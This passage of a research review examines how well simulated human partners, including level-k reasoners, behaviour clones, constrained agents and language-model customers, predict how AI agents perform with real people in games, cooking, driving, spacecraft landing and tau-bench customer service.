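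The researchers then generated 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, such as matching the other player or reaching an even total. They drew 1,500 of these games at random and recruited people, who each played one game. After exclusions, the data covered 4,249 people and 1,490 games. The table shows the probability each method typically gave to the choices people made, calculated from the ratios Manning and Horton report.

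| Prediction | Probability relative to guessing evenly |
|---|---|
| Language model with level-based instructions | 1.2 |
| Guessing evenly among the options | 1.0 |
| Nash equilibrium, with 20 per cent random choice | 0.9 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, with an average of 1.5 steps | 0.8 |
| Language model without instructions | 0.8 |

The level-based agents' most likely option matched people's choices 24 per cent of the time, and one of their three most likely options did so 53 per cent of the time. Guessing would have been right about 9 and 27 per cent of the time. Manning and Horton do not give these rates for the cognitive hierarchy model, but it did worse than guessing on the measure in the table.

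A likely reason is that the model has no choice noise above level 0. Suppose a game has ten options and every player above level 0 picks the same one. With the 22 per cent of players at level 0 choosing at random, the model gives that option a probability of 80 per cent and each of the others only 2.2 per cent, whereas random guessing gives every option 10 per cent. Under this kind of scoring, about 42 per cent of people would have to choose the favoured option for the model to do as well as guessing. The result is therefore strong evidence against applying the default cognitive hierarchy to unfamiliar games, but weak evidence against noisy versions, which had already predicted better in the laboratory and which Manning and Horton did not test.

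Standard level-k was not an option because no rule identifies the obvious level-0 choice in so many different games. For example, a large bonus can make a number other than the highest the natural starting point. The language model presumably makes up for the missing rule with what it has learned about people from text, which makes it flexible but hard to inspect.

### Whether people keep their level of reasoning

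In a level-k model, a person's level could be a lasting trait, or it could depend on the game. Arad and Rubinstein's data, which Manning and Horton reprint, show how easily the mix of apparent levels can shift. In the basic game, the most common request was 17 (level 3), chosen by 32 per cent of students, while only 12 per cent asked for 19 (level 1). In another version, a player who asked for 20 also won the bonus if the other player asked for 11. The equilibrium stayed the same, but 47 per cent of a similar group of students asked for 19, making level 1 the most common.

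The mix of levels also differed when Manning and Horton ran the basic game online with the numbers 1 to 10, where the most common choice was 8, or level 2. The same set of level-k players would have produced the same mix in both versions.

These comparisons involve different people, so they can't show whether individuals change. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* by having the same people play two families of games. They found that people's estimated levels in the two families were not correlated, and that knowing which of two people had the higher level in the first family did not help predict which would have the higher level in the second. Levels were fairly consistent across games within one family but not within the other.

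Some differences between people may still carry over, as the trait-based types described earlier weakly suggested. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) identified students who could find the best choice in a two-player guessing game, where zero never does worse than any other number. In a three-player version with machine opponents, these students chose zero more often than the others did, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.066). The ability to solve a game may thus be more stable than the level at which someone plays it, but the two versions were closely related.

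If people's levels don't carry over to a new task, a developer cannot test future users in a laboratory and use the results to build a simulated partner for each one. A population of simulated partners can still work, because it only has to include the kinds of reasoning people use in the new task, regardless of which person uses which.

### What people expect of a machine

A model fitted to human pairs includes the players' beliefs about other people. In the noisy stag-hunt population, a level-1 player expects its partner to choose at random and chooses stag with probability 0.27. If the same player believes that a machine will choose stag 90 per cent of the time, that probability rises to 0.73. An agent that always chooses stag would then average 7.3 points with this player instead of 2.7. Since the agent could get 7 points from hare, this change in belief is enough to turn always choosing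 stag from a serious failure into the right policy.

Barak and Costa-Gomes measured how people's guesses change when they play against language models in the game of guessing two thirds of the average. In April 2024, 72 students in groups of three played once with other students and once with two models, ChatGPT and Claude. The average guess was 29 with people and 23 with the models. Half of the students guessed lower with the models, by 18 points on average, while more than a third guessed higher, by an average of 7 points.

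Most of the shift came from people who chose zero, the equilibrium guess. Their share rose from 4.2 per cent (3 students) to 15.3 per cent (11 students). Six of the 11 said the models could reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, since players who all choose the same number share the prize. A modeller who matched the lower average by giving everyone a little more depth of reasoning would miss that a small group had adopted a different strategy, and that two different beliefs about the models had led to the same choice.

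The size of the effect is uncertain because the students always played with people first. In one of the four sessions, the comparison game with people was also the first task. Without that session, the difference in average guesses fell to 4.1 points and was no longer significant, although students still guessed zero more often with the models. Barak and Costa-Gomes also cite an experiment in which people adjusted to human opponents, guessing lower against graduate students than against undergraduates.

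The students who expected perfect reasoning were wrong about these models, both of which guessed 50. The mistake didn't affect the students' result, because any guess below 50 would have won. In a cooperative task, the same mistake could hurt the result, for example if a cook leaves the plates to an agent that never fetches them.

### Cooperation when the partner is a machine

In many experiments, people have cooperated less with machines than with other people, a difference known as the *machine penalty*. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, studied it with 1,152 participants in a prisoner's dilemma. Players had a new partner every round, knew whether that partner was a person or a machine, and exchanged messages before each decision. The machines were language-model agents of three kinds. Selfish agents pursued their own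 reward, cooperative agents tried to help the person, and fair agents balanced the two but slightly favored themselves.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the selfish agents and also with the cooperative ones, where the drop was about half a standard deviation. The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and people rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners. But when asked how often others would cooperate with these agents, some participants expected people to return the kindness and some expected people to take advantage of it. Fair agents occasionally broke a promise, which may have made them look harder to exploit, but this is a guess because the study doesn't isolate promise-breaking from the other differences between the agents.

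The result with cooperative agents is a problem for developers because people could cooperate less with an agent built to be as helpful as possible than a simulated partner fitted to data from human pairs would predict. The test would then overstate how well the agent does.

A machine penalty does not always appear. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one computer program in each group for ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and a token given to the group returned 0.375 to the giver. The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In both conditions, the program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's previous average.

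Among the 236 participants, the label made almost no difference. Contributions were 0.4 tokens lower with the AI label, and the data ruled out an effect larger than 5 tokens in either direction. People gave more if the rest of the group had given more in the previous round, and they tended to repeat their own last contribution. Each habit was about as strong under one label as under the other. The result held when the researchers excluded 44 people who had doubted what they were told about the group.

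The program's behaviour made no significant difference either. Participants saw only the group's total, so it was hard to tell whether the fourth player gave all 100 tokens every round or none, and they had little reason to react to whether it was a human or a machine. Mutzner and colleagues accept this limit, and suggest that the human majority in the group may also have mattered. They contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people who believed that all their partners were machines cooperated less. Punishment combined with rewards removed that difference, but punishment alone did not.

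A person in a shared kitchen can watch everything the agent does, as in a one-to-one game. But both players receive the same points, so neither gains by exploiting a helpful partner. The part of the penalty that comes from exploitation should therefore shrink, though mistaken beliefs about what the machine will do can still cause problems. This is inferred from the reward structure, because none of these three experiments used a shared score.

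### Modelling beliefs about an AI's intentions

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) paired people with an AI agent in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*. In their game, the two players move around an eight-by-eight grid. Each can reach a star and a triangle, and they score only if both finish on the same shape. They can't communicate, but each sees the other move.

The researchers began with a clone as their level-0 player. They trained it on about 136,000 moves by 152 people whom they had told which goal to reach. It predicted 79 per cent of the moves of people it had not been trained on, while a model that always took the shortest path predicted 45 per cent. A level-1 player assumes that the AI moves like this clone and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal:

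belief in goal g ∝ prior belief in g × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × π(a₂ | s₂, g) × …

where π(aᵢ | sᵢ, g) is the probability that the clone, if heading for g, would make the i-th observed move. Suppose both goals start out equally likely, and the clone steps right with probability 0.6 on its way to the star and 0.3 on its way to the triangle. After one step right, the belief that the AI wants the star is 0.67, and after three it is 0.89. Someone who expected only shortest paths would rule out a goal completely after a single stray step.

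Yu and colleagues trained one agent with the clone and another with a partner that also formed these beliefs. They compared both agents with a self-play agent and two agents trained with varied populations of partners. The table shows average scores on 10,000 random grids.

| Agent | With the clone | With the belief-forming partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 0.58 | 0.63 |
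| Maximum-entropy population | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Trained with the clone | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Trained with the belief-forming partner | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Each of the last two agents did best with the kind of partner it had practised with, which proves little by itself. The researchers then had 400 people each play 30 games with one of the five agents. The agent trained with the belief-forming partner scored significantly higher than all the others. A developer would have chosen this agent after testing with the level-1 partner, but not after testing only with the clone.

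This is good evidence that adding a step of reasoning to a clone can improve a test. It is less helpful to a developer with no data, because the level-1 partner was built on a large set of recordings from the same game. The model may also overestimate how well people read intentions. When Yu and colleagues showed participants the moves of agents that had not been trained to be easy to read, participants identified the goal only 55 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

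The clone's accuracy fell from 79 to 73 per cent in the final trial, where participants had to choose their own goal and played with different agents. Because the task and the partners changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed to the drop.

### A prediction that failed with people

A second study with a shared reward had a less encouraging result. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, combined levels of reasoning with a model of learning from memory. In their task, a medic and a firefighter repeatedly choose which of two rooms in a burning building to search. Sometimes they save more people by going together, because the firefighter can hold back the fire while the medic works. When each room holds only a few victims, they should split up.

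Each simulated player stores past choices and their outcomes, and values an option by a weighted average:

value of an option = Σ Pᵢ · uᵢ

Here uᵢ is a remembered outcome, and its weight Pᵢ is larger if the memory is recent, frequent or similar to the current situation. The level-1 learner ignores its partner's choices. The level-2 learner predicts what a level-1 partner will do and chooses the room that best fits that prediction.

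In simulations, a level-1 and a level-2 learner did better together than two learners at the same level, especially when they needed to split up. Two level-1 learners can both head for the more attractive room, while two level-2 learners can each leave it to the other.

Seow and colleagues then tested the prediction with 194 people. They hid the partner's choices, so participants could reason at level 1 at most, which should have made a level-2 partner ideal. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, teams scored 0.64 with the level-2 partner and 0.65 with the level-1 partner. They scored 0.54 with a random partner and 0.86 with an optimal one, so there was plenty of room for a level-2 partner to do better.

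The level-2 partner failed because it predicted people poorly. With default settings, its level-1 model never matched more than 65 per cent of people's choices between the two rooms, while guessing would match 50 per cent. When the researchers fitted the settings to each person, the match reached 80 per cent by the fifteenth choice. In follow-up simulations, a level-2 partner with these fitted models regained some of its advantage. The 80 per cent figure is inflated, however, because the researchers fitted the settings to the same choices they then scored.

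By contrast, Yu and colleagues' level-0 model predicted 79 per cent of moves with five options, about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect accuracy, and their simulations correctly identified the winner. The two tasks differ in many other ways, and two studies are too few to set a threshold. Together, though, they support checking the lowest level against people's behaviour before trusting the higher levels' predictions.

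### What to measure again

When the task changes, a simulated partner's equations can stay the same, but its precision, mix of levels and level-0 rule all need new data. A small study is sometimes sufficient, since one choice from each of about 100 people is enough to estimate a share near one half to within 10 percentage points.

When the partner changes from a person to a machine, the developer has to measure what people expect the machine to do and how they respond to it. Paying participants to predict the agent's next move would reveal their expectations. The developer could also have the same program play under a human label and an AI label, as Mutzner and colleagues did, but in a task where people can see its individual actions. Any difference in how people respond would then come from the label, since the program behaves the same way. How quickly people find the plates or carry an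 onion should depend much less on the label, so the developer can probably keep the settings for those speeds.

Retraining an agent can make older recordings of its human teammates misleading, because people may respond differently to the new version. When Wang and colleagues changed only the character of their agents, people's cooperation changed too. People's expectations also change as they gain experience with AI. The students in the guessing game were imagining the language models of early 2024, and a simulated partner fitted to their choices would reflect those expectations even when used to test much more capable agents.

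## Tests of agents with reasoning-based and constrained partners

The fourth premise is that reasoning-based partners expose real failures that partners that need less compute miss. Researchers have come closest to testing this in cooking, driving and spacecraft-landing tasks. They found many faults, but nobody checked whether any of them recurred with people.

### A planning partner in the kitchen

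In 2021, Knott and colleagues built an Overcooked partner that plans its actions instead of copying recorded ones. At every time step it lists the jobs that need doing, such as putting an onion in the pot, and picks one. It then chooses a movement towards that job. The table shows the partner's main settings and the ranges the researchers used to build a varied population by hand.

| Setting | What it controls | Range |
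|---|---|---|
| Greediness | Chance of doing the most urgent job instead of planning for both players | 0 to 1 |
| Horizon | Number of jobs ahead that it plans | 1 to 4 |
| Attention to the partner | Chance of leaving out a job that the other player seems to be doing | 0 to 1 |
| Persistence | Chance of keeping its current goal at each step | 0 to 1 |
| Pausing | Chance of standing still at each step | Within 0.2 of the fitted value, which averaged 0.6 |
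| Thinking | Chance of waiting after finishing part of a job | 0 to 0.4 |
| Compliance | Chance of stepping aside after bumping into the other player | 0 to 1 |
| Precision | How reliably it takes the shortest route | 1 to 20 |

The planner's short horizon and noisy movement resemble models from behavioural game theory, but the planner does not come from laboratory experiments. Knott and colleagues first fitted its settings to recorded games between people. The fitted partners were much alike, so the researchers widened the range of settings by hand, then played games with the new partners to check that they still seemed human. The variety in this population is therefore mostly the researchers' guess about how people differ.

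The researchers also trained clones on 28 to 31 recorded games from each of four new kitchens, using half of the games for practice partners and half for evaluation partners. The clones in a practice population all learned from the same games and differed only in the random starting point of their training, so they varied much less than the planners.

#### Hand-written tests

To measure robustness, Knott and colleagues wrote ten kinds of test, each with an obvious right response. In five, the kitchen is in an unusual state, for example with a finished soup left on a counter. In three, the agent has to work around its partner, which might be blocking the onion dispenser. In the other two, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice and take over the partner's jobs.

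None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent. A planner with its most capable settings scored 86, 95 and 75 per cent on the three groups, so higher scores were possible. The researchers also ran the tests on the human models themselves.

| Model of a person | Unusual kitchen | Awkward partner | Partner to be noticed over time | Average game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner fitted to recordings | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
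| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The two models earned similar scores in whole games, but the clone handled unusual situations badly. If a clone is the test partner and ignores a soup that the agent leaves on the counter, the team loses points for a mistake that is partly the clone's.

#### Planners as practice partners

Knott and colleagues used planners mainly to train agents, so their study offers only indirect evidence about using planners as test partners. Agents trained with planners generally did worse than agents trained with clones, both on the hand-written tests and in average reward. Training with 20 clones instead of one improved results, but training with 20 planners instead of one did not, and sometimes made them worse. Larger planner populations brought slow improvement, up to the maximum of 500. The researchers suspected that the planners varied too much for an agent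 to learn to work with all of them. If so, the same variety could make them good test partners, but the study did not compare how many faults each kind of partner exposed.

The researchers measured average reward with 20 partners, half of them planners and half clones. This measure often conflicted with the hand-written tests. For example, when agents began their practice games from situations in the human recordings, their test results improved, but their average reward stayed the same (with clones) or fell (with planners). Agents trained with a mixture of clones and planners earned more on average than agents trained with clones alone, but did about equally well on the tests. The whole gain came from one of the four kitchens, and it may have occurred because the evaluation partners were the same kind of mixture.

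The tests that exposed the agents' weaknesses were scripts and odd starting positions, which need no model of human reasoning. That fits the later finding by Gessler and colleagues that unfamiliar situations cause most failures with new partners. These tests are less likely to raise false alarms than an automated search, because the designers chose situations where any competent cook would know what to do. But nobody has measured how often people create these situations or how many points the agents then lose.

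### Level-k traffic on a highway

Road tests are even slower than kitchen trials. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they are as reliable as human drivers. Drivers all benefit from avoiding a crash, but they are not quite teammates, since each wants to get ahead.

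The researchers built a three-lane highway with drivers at three levels. A level-0 driver brakes if the car in front is too close or getting closer, and otherwise keeps its lane and speed. A level-1 driver learns by trial and error in traffic made up of level-0 drivers, and a level-2 driver learns among level-1 drivers. At each step, the learner receives

reward = 10,000 × safety + 5 × speed + headway + effort

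Safety is −1 if another car enters a protected zone around the driver's car, and 0 otherwise. Speed is measured relative to the middle of the permitted range. Headway is 1, 0 or −1, depending on the distance to the car in front. Effort is a small penalty for changing lane or speed, and a larger one for doing so sharply.

Li and colleagues used this traffic to test their own versions of two published controllers. The first considers 49 pairs of actions and assumes that every other car will keep its lane and speed. The second prepares for the worst response by the two cars behind it. Neither had any safety violations in level-0 traffic, but both had many in a mixture of 10 per cent level-0, 60 per cent level-1 and 30 per cent level-2 drivers, which was based on laboratory estimates. With 20 cars on the road, the first controller had a violation in about 32 per cent of 200-second runs, and adjusting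 two of its settings reduced this only to 27.5 per cent. A violation means that a car entered the protected zone, so not all of these were crashes.

Two situations caused many of the violations. In one, the controller pulls out to overtake just as the slower car in front pulls out too. In the other, the controller and a car two lanes away move into the lane between them at the same time. Both situations follow from the assumption that other cars stay in their lanes, and are familiar dangers for human drivers.

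The comparison does not show that level-k reasoning was needed to find these plausible faults. The level-0 cars never change lanes, so any traffic that does might have exposed the same faults. Li and colleagues did not try cars that copy recorded drivers or change lanes at random. Random lane-changers would probably produce more false alarms, because they would also cut in when no sensible driver would. Level-k drivers change lanes for a reason, such as a slow car ahead, which makes their conflicts more believable.

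### Level-k traffic at intersections

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to junctions without traffic lights. As in the driving model described earlier, level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary, level-1 drivers are cautious and level-2 drivers are aggressive. Each driver picks the best sequence of four actions, looking one second ahead, then carries out the first action and plans again. A neural network trained to reproduce these choices quickly matched the slower calculation in 97.8 per cent of new situations.

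The researchers compared their simulated drivers with real ones in 56 recorded scenes at a T-junction. The simulated cars were slower on average, partly because the model limits them to 5 metres per second, but as the number of cars increased, average speed changed in a similar way in both. The simulation also reproduced two of the recorded scenes closely. This is a modest check, because many models could match the trend in average speed and 56 scenes leave a wide margin of error. The comparison also doesn't show whether real drivers give way when the model predicts they will.

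Tian and colleagues then tested two controllers on a simulated road network based on part of Los Angeles. One, the adaptive controller, estimates whether each nearby car is at level 1 or level 2 and plans accordingly. The other follows a simple rule: if a car whose path crosses its own comes within 14 metres, it chooses the acceleration that keeps the two as far apart as possible. The researchers ran 2,000 simulations for each traffic condition and counted collisions and deadlocks, where a deadlock meant that the car failed to get through within five minutes.

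The adaptive controller did better overall, but it had an unfair advantage because it predicts other cars with the same level-1 and level-2 models that drive them. It could mispredict a real driver who fits neither model, and the test traffic included no such drivers.

The simulations exposed a fault in each controller. At a roundabout entrance, the adaptive controller and a cautious driver each waited for the other for so long that the run counted as a deadlock. Because of its large safety distance, the rule-based controller stopped inside a roundabout for a car that was still some way off, and an aggressive driver who had expected it to keep moving hit it.

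The second of these may be a false alarm. A level-2 driver always assumes that other cars are at level 1, however they behave, whereas a person who saw a car stopped in a roundabout would usually brake. But stopping there unexpectedly is a recognisable mistake, and an inattentive driver might well hit the car. Tian and colleagues suggest using such cases to design test-track trials, which could settle the question, but they did not run any.

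The mix of drivers also changed which safety distance looked best for the rule-based controller. In cautious traffic, 6 to 7.5 metres worked well because everyone else gave way, but the same distance caused many collisions in aggressive or mixed traffic. Distances of 11.5 to 13 metres worked well in all three kinds of traffic. A developer who tested only with cautious drivers could therefore have chosen a distance that is dangerous if real traffic contains enough drivers like the aggressive ones.

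### Later work on simulated drivers

Since then, researchers have mostly tried to make the simulated drivers more realistic. *Driver Modeling through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Behavioral Game Theory* (2020) compares level-k drivers with about 4,000 people recorded on two Californian highways. For each situation that a person met at least three times, the researchers tested whether the person's choices were consistent with the model. On average, they were consistent in 77 per cent of a driver's situations on one highway and 72 per cent on the other, compared with 34 and 15 per cent for a model that chose at random.

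These figures overstate the model's performance, because a statistical test with three observations can rarely rule anything out. With at least five observations, the pass rates fell to 73 and 64 per cent, though the random model's also fell, to 21 and 6 per cent. Pass rates also depended heavily on what the drivers could see. When they perceived distances only as close, nominal or far, their pass rate on the first highway was 40 per cent, 6 points above random choice. The 2016 highway tests had used similarly coarse categories.

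Other studies relaxed the assumption that a driver reasons at a fixed whole-number level. *Act to Reason* (2021) describes a driver that chooses its level of reasoning as it drives, and *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes* (2022) allows levels between whole numbers. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (2021), a detailed level-0 model captured most of the driving in two large sets of recordings. Simulated traffic may therefore get more of its realism from ordinary driving habits than from strategic reasoning.

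In *EvoQRE*, Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of traffic from different sources. They tested one driving planner in traffic they built from a quantal response model, and in cloned traffic, level-k traffic and traffic from a diffusion model, a generative model trained on recorded driving. In the table, fewer bits mean that the traffic model gave higher probability to what real drivers did.

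| Background traffic | Surprise at real driving, bits per action | Traffic model's collision rate | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned | 3.45 | 8.4% | 0.654 |
| Diffusion model | 2.87 | 1.9% | 0.795 |
| Level-k | 2.94 | 1.4% | 0.821 |
| Quantal response | 2.83 | 1.2% | 0.847 |

The planner scored worst when driving among cloned cars, but this is weak evidence that clones are the best at finding faults. The cloned cars had by far the most collisions and sometimes froze unrealistically, so the planner may have lost points that any planner would have lost. The reasoning-based models predicted real driving better than simple clones did, but the diffusion model, which also learned from recordings, came close to the best of them.

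Pham and colleagues also made the traffic more dangerous by lowering its precision, λ. Cars came within three seconds of a collision in 34 per cent of scenes at λ = 2, compared with 8 per cent at λ = 15. When they fitted λ to recorded driving, it averaged 7.2, with values of 9.1 for merging and 5.4 for left turns without a traffic signal. A tester who sets λ well below these values will see more failures, but many may involve mistakes that drivers rarely make.

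The evidence on driving has the same gap as the evidence on cooking, since none of these studies tested whether a controller's fault found in simulation also occurs in traffic with human drivers. Even the mix of reasoning levels still comes largely from laboratory experiments. A survey from April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, mentions estimating this mix from real traffic only as something that could make simulations more realistic.

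### Partners with human delays and perception

Simmons and colleagues gave their simulated partners physical and sensory limits rather than limits on strategic reasoning. In their game, the tested agent controls a spacecraft's main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land it alone. They share a score, which includes a gain of 100 points for landing and a loss of 100 for crashing.

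Each partner takes an average of 80 to 110 milliseconds to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to press a key. It then can't start a new action for an average of 120 to 150 milliseconds. The actual delays vary from one action to the next. Partners also overlook small changes in speed and angle. One partner might notice a change in speed only when it reaches 7 per cent of the last speed it noticed, while another needs 11 per cent. Small changes add up until the partner notices them, so it never loses track completely. These numbers all come from research on human perception and movement.

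The partners learn to fly the craft alone under these limits, and then stop learning. They have no model of their teammate and can see how the craft moves but not what the teammate does. In level-k terms, they are closest to level 0.

#### Comparison with people

To check the partners, the researchers had 20 people from their department and its circle each fly ten solo landings. They compared the flights on 22 measures, such as how long each key press lasted, and combined them into an *energy distance*:

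energy distance = 2 × average difference between the groups − average difference within each group, added together

On a scale where zero means identical groups, the constrained partners were 4.12 from the human group, and agents without the limits were 7.41 from it. For comparison, two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart, with 95 per cent of splits between 0.57 and 3.03. The limits therefore made the partners more human-like, but they were still easy to tell from people.

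| Measure in solo flights | People | Constrained partners | Unconstrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Spread of main-engine presses between players (standard deviation) | 171 ms | 49 ms | 42 ms |
| Time spent using neither control | 45% | 31% | 45% |
| Delay before correcting a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
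| Average score | 77 | 109 | 286 |
| Spread of scores between players (standard deviation) | 211 | 50 | 8 |

The partners match people best on how long they press the side thrusters, the only control they use in the joint task. They differ much less from one another than people do in main-engine presses and in skill. They also correct a tilt more than twice as fast as people, despite their built-in delays. This may be because the researchers limited how well partners see the craft's angle but not how fast it is turning, so a partner can infer a tilt from the turning before it detects the change in angle.

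#### Low scores and weak partners

Simmons and colleagues trained agents in four ways and tested them with four kinds of new partners. Every agent scored lowest with the constrained partners. Scores also varied far more among the constrained partners, with a standard deviation above 100 points for every agent, compared with 7 to 29 for the other kinds.

Some of these scores may be low only because the partners were weak. One of the four agents had practised with constrained partners, and it averaged 203.4 points with new constrained partners. A best response would score at least that much, so another agent's shortfall from 203.4 is a minimum estimate of its best-response gap. The table, calculated from the published averages, compares this shortfall with how much each agent's score drops when it plays with constrained partners instead of its own kind.

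| How the agent trained | With its own kind of partner | With constrained partners | Drop | Shortfall from 203.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 182.6 | 97.5 | 20.8 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 192.9 | 85.0 | 10.5 |
| Learning jointly with one partner | 242.7 | 173.5 | 69.2 | 29.9 |

Most of each drop may come from weak partners, since the shortfall accounts for 12 to 43 per cent of it. For population-based training, the shortfall could be due to chance. Fictitious Co-Play has the largest drop, but the agent that learned jointly with one partner has the largest shortfall.

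The true gaps could be much larger, because the agent that scored 203.4 had to play with a whole population of partners without knowing which one it had. Training a separate best response for each of the 15 test partners would give better estimates and make clear which of the very low scores were due to the agent. The researchers ran 32 training jobs at a time, each taking 8 to 12 hours, so all 15 would fit in one batch.

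Weak partners may be realistic, since people in solo flights scored even lower on average than the constrained partners did. Tests with these partners may therefore predict low team scores with people quite well, even if the agent could do little to raise those scores.

#### The planned trial with people

Simmons and colleagues have designed a study in which 100 people will each make 20 landings with each of the four kinds of agent, as well as some landings alone. The results do not appear to have been published as of early December 2026. The study should show whether the agents rank in the same order with simulated partners as with people, and the researchers plan to analyse crashes and successful landings separately. However, they have not listed specific failures in advance for the trial to confirm, so if an agent crashes with a person, the result will not show whether tests with a constrained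 partner had predicted that crash.

### The missing experiment

A decisive comparison would test the same agents with partners from three sources and record the failures each source predicts before testing the agents with people.

1. *Choose the agents and the task.* Take six finished agents trained by different methods, and do not change them afterwards. Use an Overcooked kitchen and also a version in which players see only part of the room, because almost any unusual partner may be enough to expose failures in the original game.
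2. *Build the partners.* Make 50 reasoning-based partners, 50 self-play snapshots and 50 clones. Give the clones and the reasoning-based partners the same human recordings, from people who will not take part in the trial. Build a second reasoning-based population without any recordings, since working without them is supposed to be its main advantage.
3. *Find the failures.* Give each source the same number of test games and the same computing time. Train a best response to each partner, so that weak partners and saboteurs do not count as agent failures.
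4. *Write down the predictions.* For each agent, each source gets ten. A prediction has to say what the partner does, how the agent responds and how many points this costs. For example: the partner waits by the pot with a plate, the agent fetches a plate too and stands behind it, and the team serves at least one soup fewer.
5. *Run the human trial.* Have 300 people play ordinary games with all six agents, in random order. Then have them play short games from positions that make the predicted situations likely, without telling them what to do.
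6. *Judge the results blind.* People who do not know which source made a prediction decide whether the failure happened. Others, who have not seen the predictions at all, look through the recordings for failures that no source predicted.

A prediction would count as a hit if at least three people lost points in the described way in ordinary games. If 2 per cent of people behave in a way that triggers a failure, a trial with 300 people has a 94 per cent chance of including at least three of them. The short games would help to explain the false alarms. The simulation was wrong about the agent if the agent copes well once people reach the predicted situation, and wrong about people if the agent fails there but nobody gets into that situation in ordinary play.

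With six agents, each source makes 60 predictions. If 50 per cent of the reasoning-based predictions and 30 per cent of the clones' were hits, the 20-point difference would be about 2.3 times its standard error. That is just enough to be convincing, and only if the predictions are independent. They may not be, because all ten predictions about one agent could describe the same fault. The judges should therefore merge duplicates, and a cautious researcher would use more agents.

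The hit rate alone would not be enough to compare the sources, because a source could score well by predicting only obvious failures. The researchers should also count the hits that only one source found. As a further control, they could derive predictions from a partner that moves at random and from the hand-written tests by Knott and colleagues. If these predictions covered most of what the reasoning-based partners found, developers could skip modelling human reasoning, at least for the kitchen task.

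## Language models as simulated people

A simulated cook, driver or pilot chooses from a short list of actions. But many cooperative agents are now language-model assistants, whose users can type anything. Developers usually test these assistants by instructing a second language model to act as the user.

### How tau-bench simulates a customer

The benchmark tau-bench, released in 2024, tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent can search and change a database of orders or bookings, and must follow a written company policy. A language model plays the customer, using an instruction that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no full-size clicky keyboard with a backlight is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

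The two models then exchange messages. The simulated customer is prompted to reveal information gradually, invent nothing and send a stop signal once it has reached its goal. Afterwards, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer all the information the task required. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

A test's result depends on the simulated customer as well as the agent. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the simulated customer broke its instructions in nearly a quarter of successful runs. Chen (2026) points out in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* that the customer also can't decide that the exchange isn't worth the trouble, because its instructions already specify its goal.

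### Simulated customers make the job easier

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to role-play the customers in all 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

The AI agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the easiest. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the people. Just 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 per cent of people's. Polite expressions appeared in 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages and 15 per cent of people's. In one task, returning an air purifier, GPT-4o answered in full sentences and finished in three turns, while the person typed little more than a name and postcode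 at a time and took eight turns.

One study combined six measures of similarity to people into a score from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, more capable models were not reliably better simulators, so developers can't assume that the newest models match the human score.

A simulator that lowers the success rate isn't necessarily more realistic. Four models trained specifically to simulate users or sound human all produced lower success rates than real people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, takes a more favourable view of such training, reporting that user models trained on real conversations expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. A low success rate may therefore reflect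 a weakness in either the agent or the simulator, which is the weak-partner problem again. Testing several agents with the same simulator would help, because a task they all fail is poor evidence against any one of them.

Success on tau-bench is also only loosely related to what customers think. When the program marked a conversation as a failure, people judged it successful 71 per cent of the time. They judged a third of the conversations it passed to be failures or only partial successes.

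### Different simulators, different failures

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how much the choice of simulator affects an agent's success rate. The agent was always GPT-4o, and its success rate on the retail tasks ranged from 67.0 per cent when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer to 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on 18 of these tasks. To choose the tasks, they ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. This selection set the success rate with simulated customers at 50 per cent. The rate with people in the United States was 45.2 per cent.

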